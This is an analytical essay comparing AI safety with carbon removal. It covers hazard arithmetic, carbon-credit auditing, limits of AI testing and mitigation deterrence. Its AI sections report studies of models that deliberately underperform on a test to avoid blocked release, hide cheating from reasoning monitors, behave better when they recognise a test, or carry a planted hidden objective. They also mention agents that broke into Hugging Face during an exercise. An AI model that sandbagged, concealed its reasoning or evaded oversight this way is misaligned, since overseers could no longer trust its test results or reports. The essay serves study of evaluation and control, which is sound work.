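If AI development doubles a hazard every six months and safety research halves it every eight, the hazard after $t$ months is $2^{t/6 - t/8} = 2^{t/24}$ times its original size. It rises by about 41 per cent a year despite steady progress in safety research, and quadruples in four years. If slower development stretches the doubling time to twelve months, the exponent becomes $t/12 - t/8 = -t/24$, so the hazard falls by about 29 per cent a year, to a quarter of its original size after four years. Safety research could produce the same decline with a six-month doubling time if it halved the hazard every 4.8 months, which means working about 1.7 times as fast.

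The numbers are invented, and the two rates are probably linked. Safety researchers now use AI models for much of their work, so slower AI progress might slow them down too. If their halving time also rose to twelve months, the hazard would stay level.

A more serious weakness of the formula is that it treats the hazard as one quantity that old methods keep reducing. Suppose a new model brings ten units of familiar hazard and one unit of a new kind, and existing methods remove 99 per cent of the familiar hazard and none of the new. That leaves 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 units, and perfecting the existing methods would remove only the 0.1. The attack on Hugging Face suggests this problem is realistic, since work on single agents that edit their tests was unlikely to prepare anyone for hundreds of agents that cooperate.

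### Can safety measures make the first failure worse?

Safety methods that postpone failures without preventing them may do harm. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her falling eventually, so with it she may die instead of breaking a few bones. The philosophers present the example as a puzzle in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion hardly anyone will accept.

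Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will happen sooner or later. (They suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. **Getting worse.** The greater AI's expected power at the time of its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. **Comparison.** You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
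4. **Common decency.** If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

The argument implies that people should not make AI safer, because a safer system lets its makers go on to build a more powerful one. It does not apply to most ordinary precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel, which does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer only delays the next one, which will then be worse. Safety would have to become almost perfect, and they see several obstacles. Safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches, which limits how reliable they can be. Each step closer to perfection is also harder, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting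 the bullseye, while causing damage requires no such precision. Developers could use powerful AI to improve safety, but even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

People who favour mitigation accept that failures will happen and want to limit the damage. They reject the premise that a more powerful system must do more damage. The philosophers reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and may also change when failures happen. If it only makes the timing less predictable, the expected damage can still rise. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year, from 2 units in year one to 32 in year five. The expected damage is 8 units if the failure comes in year three, but 17 if it is equally likely to come in year one or year five. The philosophers concede that some measures both prevent failures and reduce their damage,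 and that these might be a very good idea.

The third group of opponents that Cappelen and colleagues consider, the holists, look beyond the first failure. Some hope to learn from it, and others think the benefits of AI will outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to every later climb, and that nobody can confidently weigh speculative benefits against a final catastrophe. In the most interesting holist example, a terrorist will blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, since the town is now first, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be so sure of what AI will do, and that safety measures might bring the final catastrophe forward by attracting investment, though they allow that the case is complicated. I think the example weakens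 their argument more than they admit, because it shows that the size of the first failure can be a poor guide to how badly things go overall.

A lasting solution to alignment would defeat the premise that failure is certain, even if some risk remained. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent in the first year. If it stays at 5 per cent a year, a catastrophe is certain eventually. If it rises by 41 per cent a year, as in the faster race above, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years is about 45 per cent. If it falls by 29 per cent a year, the chance is about 13 per cent over five years and only about 16 per cent over all time, because each later year adds less. But the risk has to keep falling, which requires alignment methods that carry over from each generation of AI to the next.

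A method that might not last is harder to defend. Suppose that failure is certain to come soon without the method, and that with it any failure would come later and be four times as bad. If the method has a probability $p$ of preventing failure altogether, the expected damage is $4(1-p)$, compared with 1 without the method. On these numbers, the method is worth using only if $p$ exceeds 75 per cent.

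That calculation assumes that developers use the extra time to build more powerful systems. If they instead held AI at its present level while researchers worked, a later failure would be no worse than an early one.

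## How would anyone know that the hazard was gone?

If developers held AI at its present level while researchers worked on alignment, somebody would eventually have to judge whether the work had succeeded. They would rely on tests, many of them run by companies that want to release the models being tested. Buyers of carbon removal face a simpler version of this problem. They never see the carbon dioxide they pay to have removed, and sellers earn more by reporting that they removed more.

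### Counting a removed tonne

Carbon removal is easiest to measure with direct air capture. Operators meter the carbon dioxide they pump underground and subtract the emissions from running the plant. If they bury 10,000 tonnes and cause 1,500 tonnes of emissions by using electricity and chemicals, they have removed 8,500. Foresters have to estimate the carbon in a forest from the trunk sizes of a sample of trees.

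A carbon credit is a claim about what a project changed, so measuring the stored carbon correctly is not enough. Suppose a landowner plants trees on a pasture, and the trees take up 10,000 tonnes over thirty years.

The baseline is what would have happened without the project. If the landowner would otherwise have abandoned the pasture, and shrubs growing there would have taken up 3,000 tonnes, the project removed only 7,000.

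Additionality means that a project would not have gone ahead without the money from credits. If a government grant had already paid for planting trees, they would have been planted without the buyer's money. A company that emits 10,000 tonnes and buys these credits has not offset any of its emissions.

Leakage is the emissions that a project shifts elsewhere. If the landowner moves the cattle off the pasture and clears a wood to make room for them, the carbon released from that wood counts against the project.

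Durability is how long the carbon stays out of the air. A fire in year 31 could return most of the 10,000 tonnes, long after the landowner sold the credits.

### Credits that changed little

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The studies either compared each project with something similar that earned no credits, such as a neighbouring forest or households without a new stove, or recalculated its claims from published measurements. The projects had earned 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those ever issued, and each credit stands for one tonne. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16 per cent of the credits were real emission reductions and that 812 million probably were not, which is more tonnes than Germany emits in a year.

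The results varied widely by project type. About 68 per cent of the credits for destroying HFC-23, the by-product gas that factories now under-report, represented real emission reductions. The share was 25 per cent for protecting forests from clearance and 11 per cent for giving households more efficient stoves. The studies found no statistically significant reduction from wind farms in China or better forest management in the United States.

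The baseline for the American forest credits was flawed. Landowners earned credits if their land held more carbon than the average for similar forests in the region. One study of 90 projects found that the owners who joined had already been cutting fewer trees for decades, so they could earn credits without changing anything. The Chinese wind farms failed on additionality, because developers would probably have built them without the credits. Farms with income from credits were not measurably less profitable than those without it.

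In India, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random. The households with new stoves did not burn significantly less wood, and 40 per cent of them kept using the old stove as well. Probst and colleagues note that people may also cook differently when somebody is watching, which biases the kitchen tests that many projects rely on. The most reliable method is to put a meter on the stove or the fuel.

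Even careful researchers disagree about baselines, because nobody can observe the forest that would have existed without the project. Two teams that studied the same 26 forest-protection projects estimated that 10.5 per cent and 18.5 per cent of the credits were real, and their rankings of individual projects agreed only moderately. Most of the 14 studies also left out leakage, so the true share could be lower.

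Nearly all of these credits were for avoiding emissions rather than removing carbon dioxide. The finding therefore does not apply to direct air capture, where the gas is metered into a well and is easier to check. It matters more for tree planting and soil carbon, which also depend on a guessed baseline.

### How long is long enough?

Some scientists, including Brunner, Hausfather and Knutti (*Durability of carbon dioxide removal is critical for Paris climate goals*, 2024), hold that storing carbon dioxide for less than 1,000 years cannot cancel fossil emissions. The paper bases this on climate-model runs that simulate different storage times over the next 500 years, as Hausfather explains on Skeptical Science, a website about climate research.

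Storing removed carbon for only a short time is not enough. Suppose a country emits 10 million tonnes a year and removes 10 million, but each removed tonne returns to the air after a century. For the first hundred years, its net emissions are zero. After that, 10 million tonnes of old carbon return every year on top of the new emissions, so the country has to remove 20 million tonnes a year to stay at zero. After two centuries it has to remove 30 million, and the amount keeps growing even though its new emissions stay the same.

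Temporary storage can still lower the peak temperature in ambitious scenarios and delay warming in others, which gives people more time to adapt (*Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, 2026). He, Riahi and colleagues (2026) object to policies that treat a tonne removed temporarily as equal to one removed permanently, because this contradicts climate physics. As the title of their paper, *Temporary carbon dioxide removal to offset short-lived climate forcers*, suggests, temporary removal is a better match for gases that leave the air quickly, such as methane.

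### Europe's rules

The European Union has tried to settle these disputes by law. Mondaq's *A New EU Framework For Carbon Removals And Carbon Farming* (2026) summarises its voluntary scheme, in which a private certifier audits a project and then issues certified units that the operator can sell. The first detailed rules took effect on 7 May 2026 and cover direct air capture, the capture of carbon dioxide from burning plant matter, and biochar.

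The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 3.2.2026 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3012* (2026) sets the baseline for all three methods at zero. The Commission reasons that operators have no economic reason to remove carbon dioxide without public support or income from credits, so it counts every project as additional. This avoids guesswork about individual projects, but the assumption could become outdated if governments began paying the full cost of removal. The Commission intends to review the rules at least every four years.

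On leakage, the Commission expects the extra demand for plant matter not to cause significant clearing of land, and operators must report what they use so that the Commission can check. On durability, operators must bury the gas in licensed sites, where the law sets out who is liable for leaks. Biochar needs no monitoring once a farmer has put it in the soil. The Commission credits only the part it expects to last "at least several centuries", which may fall short of the 1,000 years that Brunner and colleagues ask for.

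Rules for farms and forests take effect on 17 December 2026, and the first projects should follow in 2027, according to Portfolio's *Tervekből valóság* (2026). Land qualifies for tree planting only if trees covered less than 10 per cent of it during the previous 20 years, which should exclude landowners who cut down a forest to replant it. Soil is harder to check, because regular sampling could cost much of what a farmer earns from credits, so certifiers will rely heavily on computer models and satellites. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch examined these methods in *Faulty to the core 2* (2026) and called the results "troubling".

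Enforcement is weaker than the rules. National authorities supervise the firms that do the audits, but they can only report and publish violations, according to the European Law Blog's *Carbon Certificates under a European Legal Framework*. The Dutch Emissions Authority fears that a project that loses its certificate could get another from an auditor in a different country. The Commission can withdraw recognition from a whole certification scheme, but it rarely does so under comparable laws.

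This matters more now that the Commission has proposed counting permanent removals in the EU's emissions trading system, which limits how much factories and power stations may emit. A factory could then emit an extra tonne for each tonne certified as removed, so a false certificate would add to warming. In December, 24 companies signed or planned purchases of more than 390,000 tonnes for over €120 million, according to The Brussels Times' *€120m pledged for carbon removal in EU-backed private sector push* (2026). That is about €300 a tonne, and the total is still less than five minutes of the world's emissions.

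### Testing what a model does

The most direct way to check an AI model is to give it tasks and look at what it does. Such tests can prove a fault exists. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that early versions of Claude Opus 4 reached record rates of deception, most of which Anthropic dealt with before releasing the model. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence that none exists, because a fault may appear only in situations that nobody tried.

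Automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, covers many more situations than people could test by hand. But the auditing model explores only the kinds of scenario that people give it, and the model that grades the conversations can make mistakes. Anthropic also uses audit results to guide its training, which is sensible but makes the audit less independent, just as a pupil's mark means less if the teacher has been coaching for that exam. However, Leike adds that other evidence, including fixed tests and users' impressions, points the same way as the audits.

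Rare failures are a problem even for a perfect test. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and testers run $n$ independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually ask how large $p$ could be before a clean record would be surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

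If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses, and people use a popular model more than a million times a day. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to show that the rate is probably below one in a million. Even that rate might be too high for a failure that could kill thousands of people.

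The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. An attacker who searches for requests that make a model fail will find them far more often than random trials would. And a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. If it recognises 2,700 of the 3,000 trials, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no bound on how often it would fail in real use.

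### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research and OpenAI designed their September 2025 study around this problem, testing whether training could stop a model from scheming, which they define as secretly pursuing misaligned goals. They argued that a convincing test has to use situations very unlike those in the training, include a model that already has a bad goal, and establish whether good behaviour depends on the model recognising that it is being tested.

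Researchers could not measure scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. In one scenario, a model taking a chemistry test found a note saying that models scoring above 50 per cent would not be released. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reasoned that it should get some answers wrong to stay below the limit.

The researchers gave a smaller model, o4-mini, the same training in written principles as o3, and tested both in more than 180 scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, about as steeply as for o3. After training, o3 still acted covertly in 0.4 per cent of cases, or one in 250, although the scenarios were designed to tempt the model and ordinary use would seldom do so.

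In another experiment, researchers first trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and then gave it the same anti-scheming training. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but the researchers could still provoke misbehaviour when they tried harder.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found that recognizing this made covert actions rarer, so they could not attribute the whole decline to the written principles.

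Suppose, for illustration, that a model acts covertly in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, researchers measure a rate of 1 per cent. If further training teaches it to recognise 99 per cent, they measure 0.1 per cent. The measured rate falls to a tenth, but the model behaves no better in real use. Nobody knows how much of the fall in the actual study happened this way.

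Anthropic has some evidence that the effect can be small. If awareness had been hiding bad behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5, the model should have scored worse once the company removed the training data that made it prone to recognise tests. Leike reports that it ended up "both a lot less eval aware and a lot less misaligned". This is good evidence that awareness was not hiding bad behaviour, but it is not conclusive. The removed data may have encouraged misbehaviour for other reasons, and the audit scores may still miss faults unrelated to awareness.

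A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a real company, did so while working on what they knew was an exercise.

### Looking inside

If a model might be pretending to behave well, researchers can look inside it for patterns in the numbers it computes that correspond to ideas such as deception. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that in about 13 per cent of audit conversations the model said it might be in a test. Its researchers then suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion and ran the tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became moderately more common. This gives a rough measure of how much the model's awareness of being tested was improving its score, which nobody could get by reading its answers.

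Anthropic also tested its methods in a blind trial in 2025. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four other teams tried to discover the objective. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed. Outside testers usually can only talk to the model too.

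However, the three successful teams knew there was something to find, and a planted objective may be easier to spot than one that developed by itself. Researchers can also recognise only some of the patterns inside a model, so a model may be deceptive even if they find no sign of it.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can use another program to check it for signs of trouble. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. A weaker model that monitored its reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only its actions.

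The researchers then trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag. After a lot of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended that developers not train directly on the reasoning, even though this means tolerating some reasoning that looks bad.

A model's written reasoning can also leave things out when nobody has trained the model to hide them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the right answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Monitoring probably works better for long, difficult tasks, because a model has to write down more of its working to complete them.

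Later OpenAI research, *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), fits that explanation. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. A weak monitor also did better against a strong model when the monitor had more time to think, and better still when it could read the strong model's reasoning. The researchers suggested that a company could sometimes replace a larger model with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model would do the work as well and be easier to monitor, but would cost more to run.

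These results may not last. The Apollo Research and OpenAI study warns that monitoring becomes less reliable as models' reasoning drifts away from ordinary English. Models might also learn to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines all these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers have to state and support every assumption. The idea spread in British industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry recommended requiring operators to explain to a regulator why their platforms were safe, rather than only follow a list of rules.

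Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in 2024 and described four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try even if it could, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. The first argument stops working once models become capable enough. The second can show that the hazard is masked, since it depends on keeping the safeguards in place. Only the third would establish that developers had removed the hazard, and it is the hardest to support because it requires evidence of how the model would behave if it had a real chance to do harm.

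A written safety argument can be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the key dangers and left about 40 per cent of the identified hazards open. He blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer could likewise assume that a model is safe because it has passed many tests.

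### Who checks the seller?

Carbon project developers and AI companies both profit from a favourable result, so both need somebody else to check their work. The carbon market shows that an outside auditor may not be enough. The projects that Probst and colleagues studied had passed audits by approved third parties, who followed official methods that were too generous. Developers could choose among methods and data, and they had an incentive to choose the ones that produced the most credits. Advisers can also have interests of their own. According to Euronews' *Deloitte's dual role raises conflict-of-interest concerns in EU carbon market* (2026), Deloitte is buying EU-certified removals while advising the Commission on how businesses may use them.

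Outside researchers who study AI depend even more on the companies they examine. Anyone can compare satellite pictures of a protected forest with those of its neighbours without the owner's consent, but researchers need the developer's permission to examine the internals of a private AI model. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. Evaluators placed permanently inside the companies would have better access, but they would also need the right to publish their findings and some way to make the company act on them.

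Carbon auditors also have the advantage of a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a forest is the same as a tonne from a power station, so researchers can compare what projects claimed with what they achieved, and they put the difference at 812 million tonnes. They can sometimes also check the total against measurements of the air, as they did when they discovered the illegal production of CFC-11. Alignment has no such unit or independent check.

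The second advantage is that a forest cannot react to being measured. The people who run a carbon project can, and some of them do. Lambert Schneider found in 2011 that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits for destroying it. But they could not change how much heat the gas traps, and Schneider could detect the manipulation in their production records. An AI model may itself recognise that it is being tested, and a better model will probably be better at recognising this.

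A buyer who distrusts carbon credits can also leave a margin for error. If about 16 per cent of credits are real, a company could buy six for every tonne it emits, or pay more for carbon removal that can be metered. Buying extra credits doesn't help if the projects achieve nothing, but the buyer can find out which kinds of project those are. An AI developer can add more tests and safeguards, but without a unit for measuring the hazard it cannot work out how many would be enough.

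## Does the prospect of a fix weaken restraint?

A company that buys carbon credits usually does so to keep emitting. If the credits are false, it may cut its emissions less than it would have without them. Governments can make the same mistake on a larger scale if they cut emissions slowly because they expect engineers to remove the carbon dioxide from the air later. Climate researchers call this mitigation deterrence, and the AMDEG project's *Mitigation deterrence effects of GGRs* (2020), a briefing note on carbon removal, likens it to rewarding yourself with an extra doughnut for going on a run.

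### Moral hazard, risk compensation and crowding out

Many people call this problem moral hazard, an insurance term for taking less care when somebody else will bear the loss. A driver insured against theft, for example, may not bother to lock the car.

Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, call "moral hazard" a misnomer for solar geoengineering. Wagner explains more fully that insurance involves two parties, one of whom protects the other, whereas here the same society would choose both the cooling and the emissions. A better term is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because you have taken a precaution, as a cyclist might ride faster with a helmet on. Crowding out is a more neutral term for any case in which more of one response leads to less of another, whatever the motives. The situation is closer to moral hazard if a government provides the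 fix and private companies relax because of it. Burning coal was already a moral hazard in the insurer's sense, since the owner of a power station suffers only a tiny share of the warming it causes.

Whatever the name, the damage depends on how strongly people respond. Recall that harm is the amount of an activity multiplied by the harm per unit, $h$. Suppose a fix lowers $h$, and people respond by doing more of the activity, in proportion to $h^{-\varepsilon}$. Then

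$$\text{harm} \propto h^{-\varepsilon} \times h = h^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If people don't respond, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and halving $h$ halves the harm. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, halving $h$ cuts the harm by 29 per cent. At 1 the harm stays the same, and at 1.5 it rises by 41 per cent.

Economists have tried to measure this response for cars. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American safety rules had made people drive more dangerously and had saved few lives overall, which would put $\varepsilon$ close to 1. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used differences in when American states had passed seat belt laws. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths, and found no significant sign of more reckless driving.

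A seat belt at least exists. A promised technology can lead people to take more risk without ever lowering $h$.

### Thirty years of promises

McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that the prospect of a technological fix has repeatedly weakened restraint in climate policy. They divide the period from the Rio summit to the Paris Agreement into five phases, each with its own kind of target and hoped-for technologies.

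| Phase | Form of the target | Promised technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stable greenhouse gas levels | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Parts per million of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture on fossil plants, first scenarios for bioenergy with capture |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A total carbon budget | Carbon removal, mainly bioenergy with capture |
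| Paris, 2015 | A limit on temperature | More kinds of carbon removal |

Bioenergy with carbon capture illustrates how the prospect of a fix can weaken restraint. Modellers first included it because it made a climate target cheaper to meet. Operators could remove carbon dioxide from the air late in the century, so power companies could keep their coal plants for longer. Emissions kept rising, and before long modellers could hardly find a way to meet the same targets without it, although almost nobody had built such a plant. Carbon capture on fossil plants weakened restraint more directly, because developers could keep building new plants on the promise that they were "ready" for capture equipment.

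McLaren and Markusson think scientists and modellers often made these promises in good faith, and that the delay may have become visible only afterwards. They also predicted that if politicians keep asking for scenarios that meet 1.5°C or 2°C while the carbon budget runs out, modellers will have little choice but to add solar geoengineering.

The history is plausible, but it cannot show how much the promises mattered, because we can't observe the same thirty years without them. The examples come mainly from Britain. Governments that did not want to cut emissions might have found another excuse, and some were reluctant from the start. President George H. W. Bush told the Rio summit that the American way of life was not up for negotiation, before most of these technologies entered the debate. The list of promises also omits cheap solar panels, which did arrive.

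The prospect of substitutes made governments more willing to limit CFCs under the ozone treaty. But substitutes replace the dangerous product, whereas carbon removal and solar geoengineering let people keep burning fossil fuels. The prospect of a fix therefore seems most likely to weaken restraint when the fix allows the old activity to continue.

### How large could the effect be?

McLaren has also estimated how much extra carbon dioxide could be in the air by 2100 if hopes of carbon removal weaken emission cuts. He was looking for a plausible worst case and counted three effects:

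- **Substitution and failure.** Governments plan on removal instead of some cuts, and the removal never happens. This adds 180 to 840 billion tonnes.
- **Rebounds.** Oil companies use captured carbon dioxide to push more oil out of the ground, or farmers clear land to grow fuel crops. This adds 90 to 490 billion tonnes.
- **Imagined offsets.** Many people count on the same removal. If volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes, the volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a buyer of credits may each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. This adds 670 to 1,090 billion tonnes.

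These cannot all reach their maximum together, because the same emissions cut can be abandoned only once. McLaren's total is about 1,360 to 2,000 billion tonnes, or 31 to 46 years of emissions at the present rate. That would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming on his central estimate, and up to 1.4°C if the climate responds strongly.

The largest item, imagined offsets, is also the weakest. McLaren took all the emission cuts that forecasters expected to cost more than $100 a tonne, subtracted the emissions still allowed by the carbon budget and the removal projected in models, and counted the rest as at risk. This measures the cuts that governments and companies could give up and is not evidence that they will. The substitution estimate has a firmer basis, since modelling studies suggest that about 70 per cent of planned removal takes the place of emission cuts. At that rate, more than 70 per cent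 of the promised removal has to happen for the atmosphere to end up with less carbon than if nobody had planned on removal.

Grant et al. (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, studied the same substitution using a model that searches for the cheapest way to meet a temperature target. For a target of 1.75°C, the world emitted 28.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 in the model if carbon removal was certain to work, and 12.1 billion without removal. The prospect of removal therefore displaced 16.5 billion tonnes of emissions cuts in that year. This amount depends partly on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the model marks down future costs. At a rate of 1 per cent instead of the 5 per cent used here, later generations' costs have more weight and the difference shrinks to 9.4 billion tonnes.

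Grant et al. then modelled a case in which it is uncertain until after 2030 whether removal will work. Even with only a 20 per cent chance of failure, the cheapest plan for 1.75°C cut 2030 emissions to about 12 billion tonnes, almost as low as if removal were certain to fail. The target could not be met in the model if cuts were delayed and removal then failed, so the plan had to allow for failure even when it was unlikely. This result follows partly from treating the target as absolute. A government that would tolerate a slight overshoot could take more risk, and the model's plans were less cautious under the looser 2°C target. Across their scenarios, the extra cut ranges from 3 to 17 billion tonnes.

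They also simulated planners who never learn. Each decade the planners relied on removal arriving in the next, and it never did. Emissions exceeded the 1.75°C budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, which added about 0.3°C. In the opposite scenario, planners cut emissions as though removal would never work, then used it as an extra when it did. That removed a further 825 billion tonnes from the air and left end-of-century warming at about 1.2°C. This approach cost about 20 per cent more than meeting the target without removal.

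Total emissions are still rising, so a fall to either 28.6 or 12.1 billion tonnes by 2030 is no longer possible. The gap between the two paths still shows how much a planner who only minimised cost would slacken, but actual governments may slacken more or less.

### Do people slacken when they hear of a fix?

Experiments can answer part of this question. *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk et al., 2016) compared participants who were told about stratospheric aerosol injection with others who had not heard about it, more than 650 people in all. An earlier version, quoted by carbondioxide-removal.eu (2015), reports that the informed participants did more to reduce emissions than the others.

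Cherry's *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* describes a game where groups could spend money to avert a simulated disaster. When players could also use solar geoengineering, they invested more in cutting emissions on average. One possible reason is that the player who wants the most geoengineering can impose it on everyone, which economists call the free-driver problem. The others might spend more on cutting emissions so that nobody has a reason to use it.

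In Andrews, Delton and Kline's *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), one player acted as a policymaker who decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others acted as citizens who contributed to emission cuts. The citizens did not contribute less when geoengineering was available. However, the policymakers wrongly expected this moral hazard, which often stopped them from using geoengineering when it would have helped the group.

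A much larger experiment tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users. Compared with ordinary climate messages, those mentioning solar geoengineering or carbon removal generally did not change users' willingness to support an American environmental charity. Only extreme messengers and framings had an effect.

Some researchers conclude that a drastic remedy can alarm people into cutting emissions more. People may reason that if scientists are seriously discussing spraying droplets into the stratosphere, the problem must be worse than they thought. They may also support cuts because they think the remedy would not work, or because they find it immoral. Any of these would explain the results of Merk et al., but none can be relied on to keep people cutting emissions. Tree planting isn't alarming, so the effect may not extend to carbon removal. Alarm can also wear off. Legal Planet's *Arguments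 over Solar Geoengineering Research* describes the fear that research will "normalise" geoengineering, so that people come to see it as an ordinary option and rely on it too much. An experiment that measures people's reaction soon after they hear about the idea cannot show what they will think after twenty years of research programmes.

The participants also had no financial stake in coal. Wagner and Merk call crowding out "clearly real" and expect vested interests to use geoengineering as another reason to do too little, but they say this is no excuse for refusing to research it. Halstead (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, finds it "extremely unclear" whether aerosol injection would reduce people's willingness to cut emissions. The experiments suggest that individuals seldom reduce their efforts, while the history and the models concern governments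 and companies that plan decades ahead, and nobody has run an experiment on those.

### When the fix is also the product

Alignment research could speed up AI development even if nobody became complacent about the danger, because AI companies earn more from models that do what customers ask. Solar geoengineering, by contrast, would not increase a power company's earnings from its coal plants.

Critics of alignment research usually have in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Researchers working on AI safety helped to develop it. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT, which attracted an enormous number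 of users, and its rivals hurried to release their own chatbots. The critics argue that a safety technique turned an awkward research tool into a product companies could sell, and that the sales paid for the race that followed.

Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, replied in 2023 that it mattered less to commercial success than critics supposed, because companies could have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers. He also argued that holding the method back would have left people underestimating what the models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. Christiano has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Zhou and colleagues' experiment supports part of it, since their model became a good assistant after training on only 1,000 examples. Somebody would probably have made a popular chatbot before long. The size of the acceleration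 depends on whether that would have taken three months or two years, which is a guess.

Work that people call safety research may also be ordinary work on making models more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues measured how closely many language models' scores on safety tests tracked their scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and knowledge. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, so a company could improve its safety scores just by building a more powerful model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Other safety tests showed little connection with general ability, and on some, such as those for knowledge useful in making weapons, more capable models did worse.

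The correlation doesn't prove that work on safety makes models more capable, since a better model will answer a question about common misconceptions more accurately whether or not anyone tried to make it honest. But the correlation does suggest two ways money for safety could increase the hazard. Some of it may pay for general ability, and regulators may take the rising scores as evidence that restraint is unnecessary. Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on measures of safety that do not simply rise with general ability. A measure of cheating on tasks would be a good candidate, since OpenAI's agents became more skilful at cheating as they became more capable.

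In terms of the formula, AI companies would be responding to a lower $h$ by building more, just as the climber in Cappelen and colleagues' example goes higher because she has chalk. But a fix could also strengthen restraint, because governments may find it easier to ban unsafe models once a safe one can do the same job, just as substitutes made it easier to ban CFCs.

Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$ for AI. The evidence is a disputed history of one technique and a correlation between test scores. Competition makes the history especially hard to interpret, because companies that fear their rivals will hurry whether or not alignment is going well. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with terms that depended on how far ahead of its competitors it was.

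Researchers could improve on this by repeating the experiment of Merk et al. with AI. They could tell some people about progress in alignment, others about recent failures and others about neither, then ask them all how strongly they support limits on development. The participants should include officials and company managers, whose decisions matter more than those of the general public. Games like the one that Andrews, Delton and Kline ran could let players choose both how fast to build and how much to spend on safety.

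Company records would be more informative. Before each release, a company could write down whether it would have released the model, or given it the same access to other computers, without its latest safeguards. Outside researchers could then compare uses whose safeguards had improved with other uses, much as Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with other chemicals. If companies expanded the uses with improved safeguards much faster, $\varepsilon$ would be well above zero. The comparison would still miss a speed-up across all uses.

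### Why delay one kind of research and not the other?

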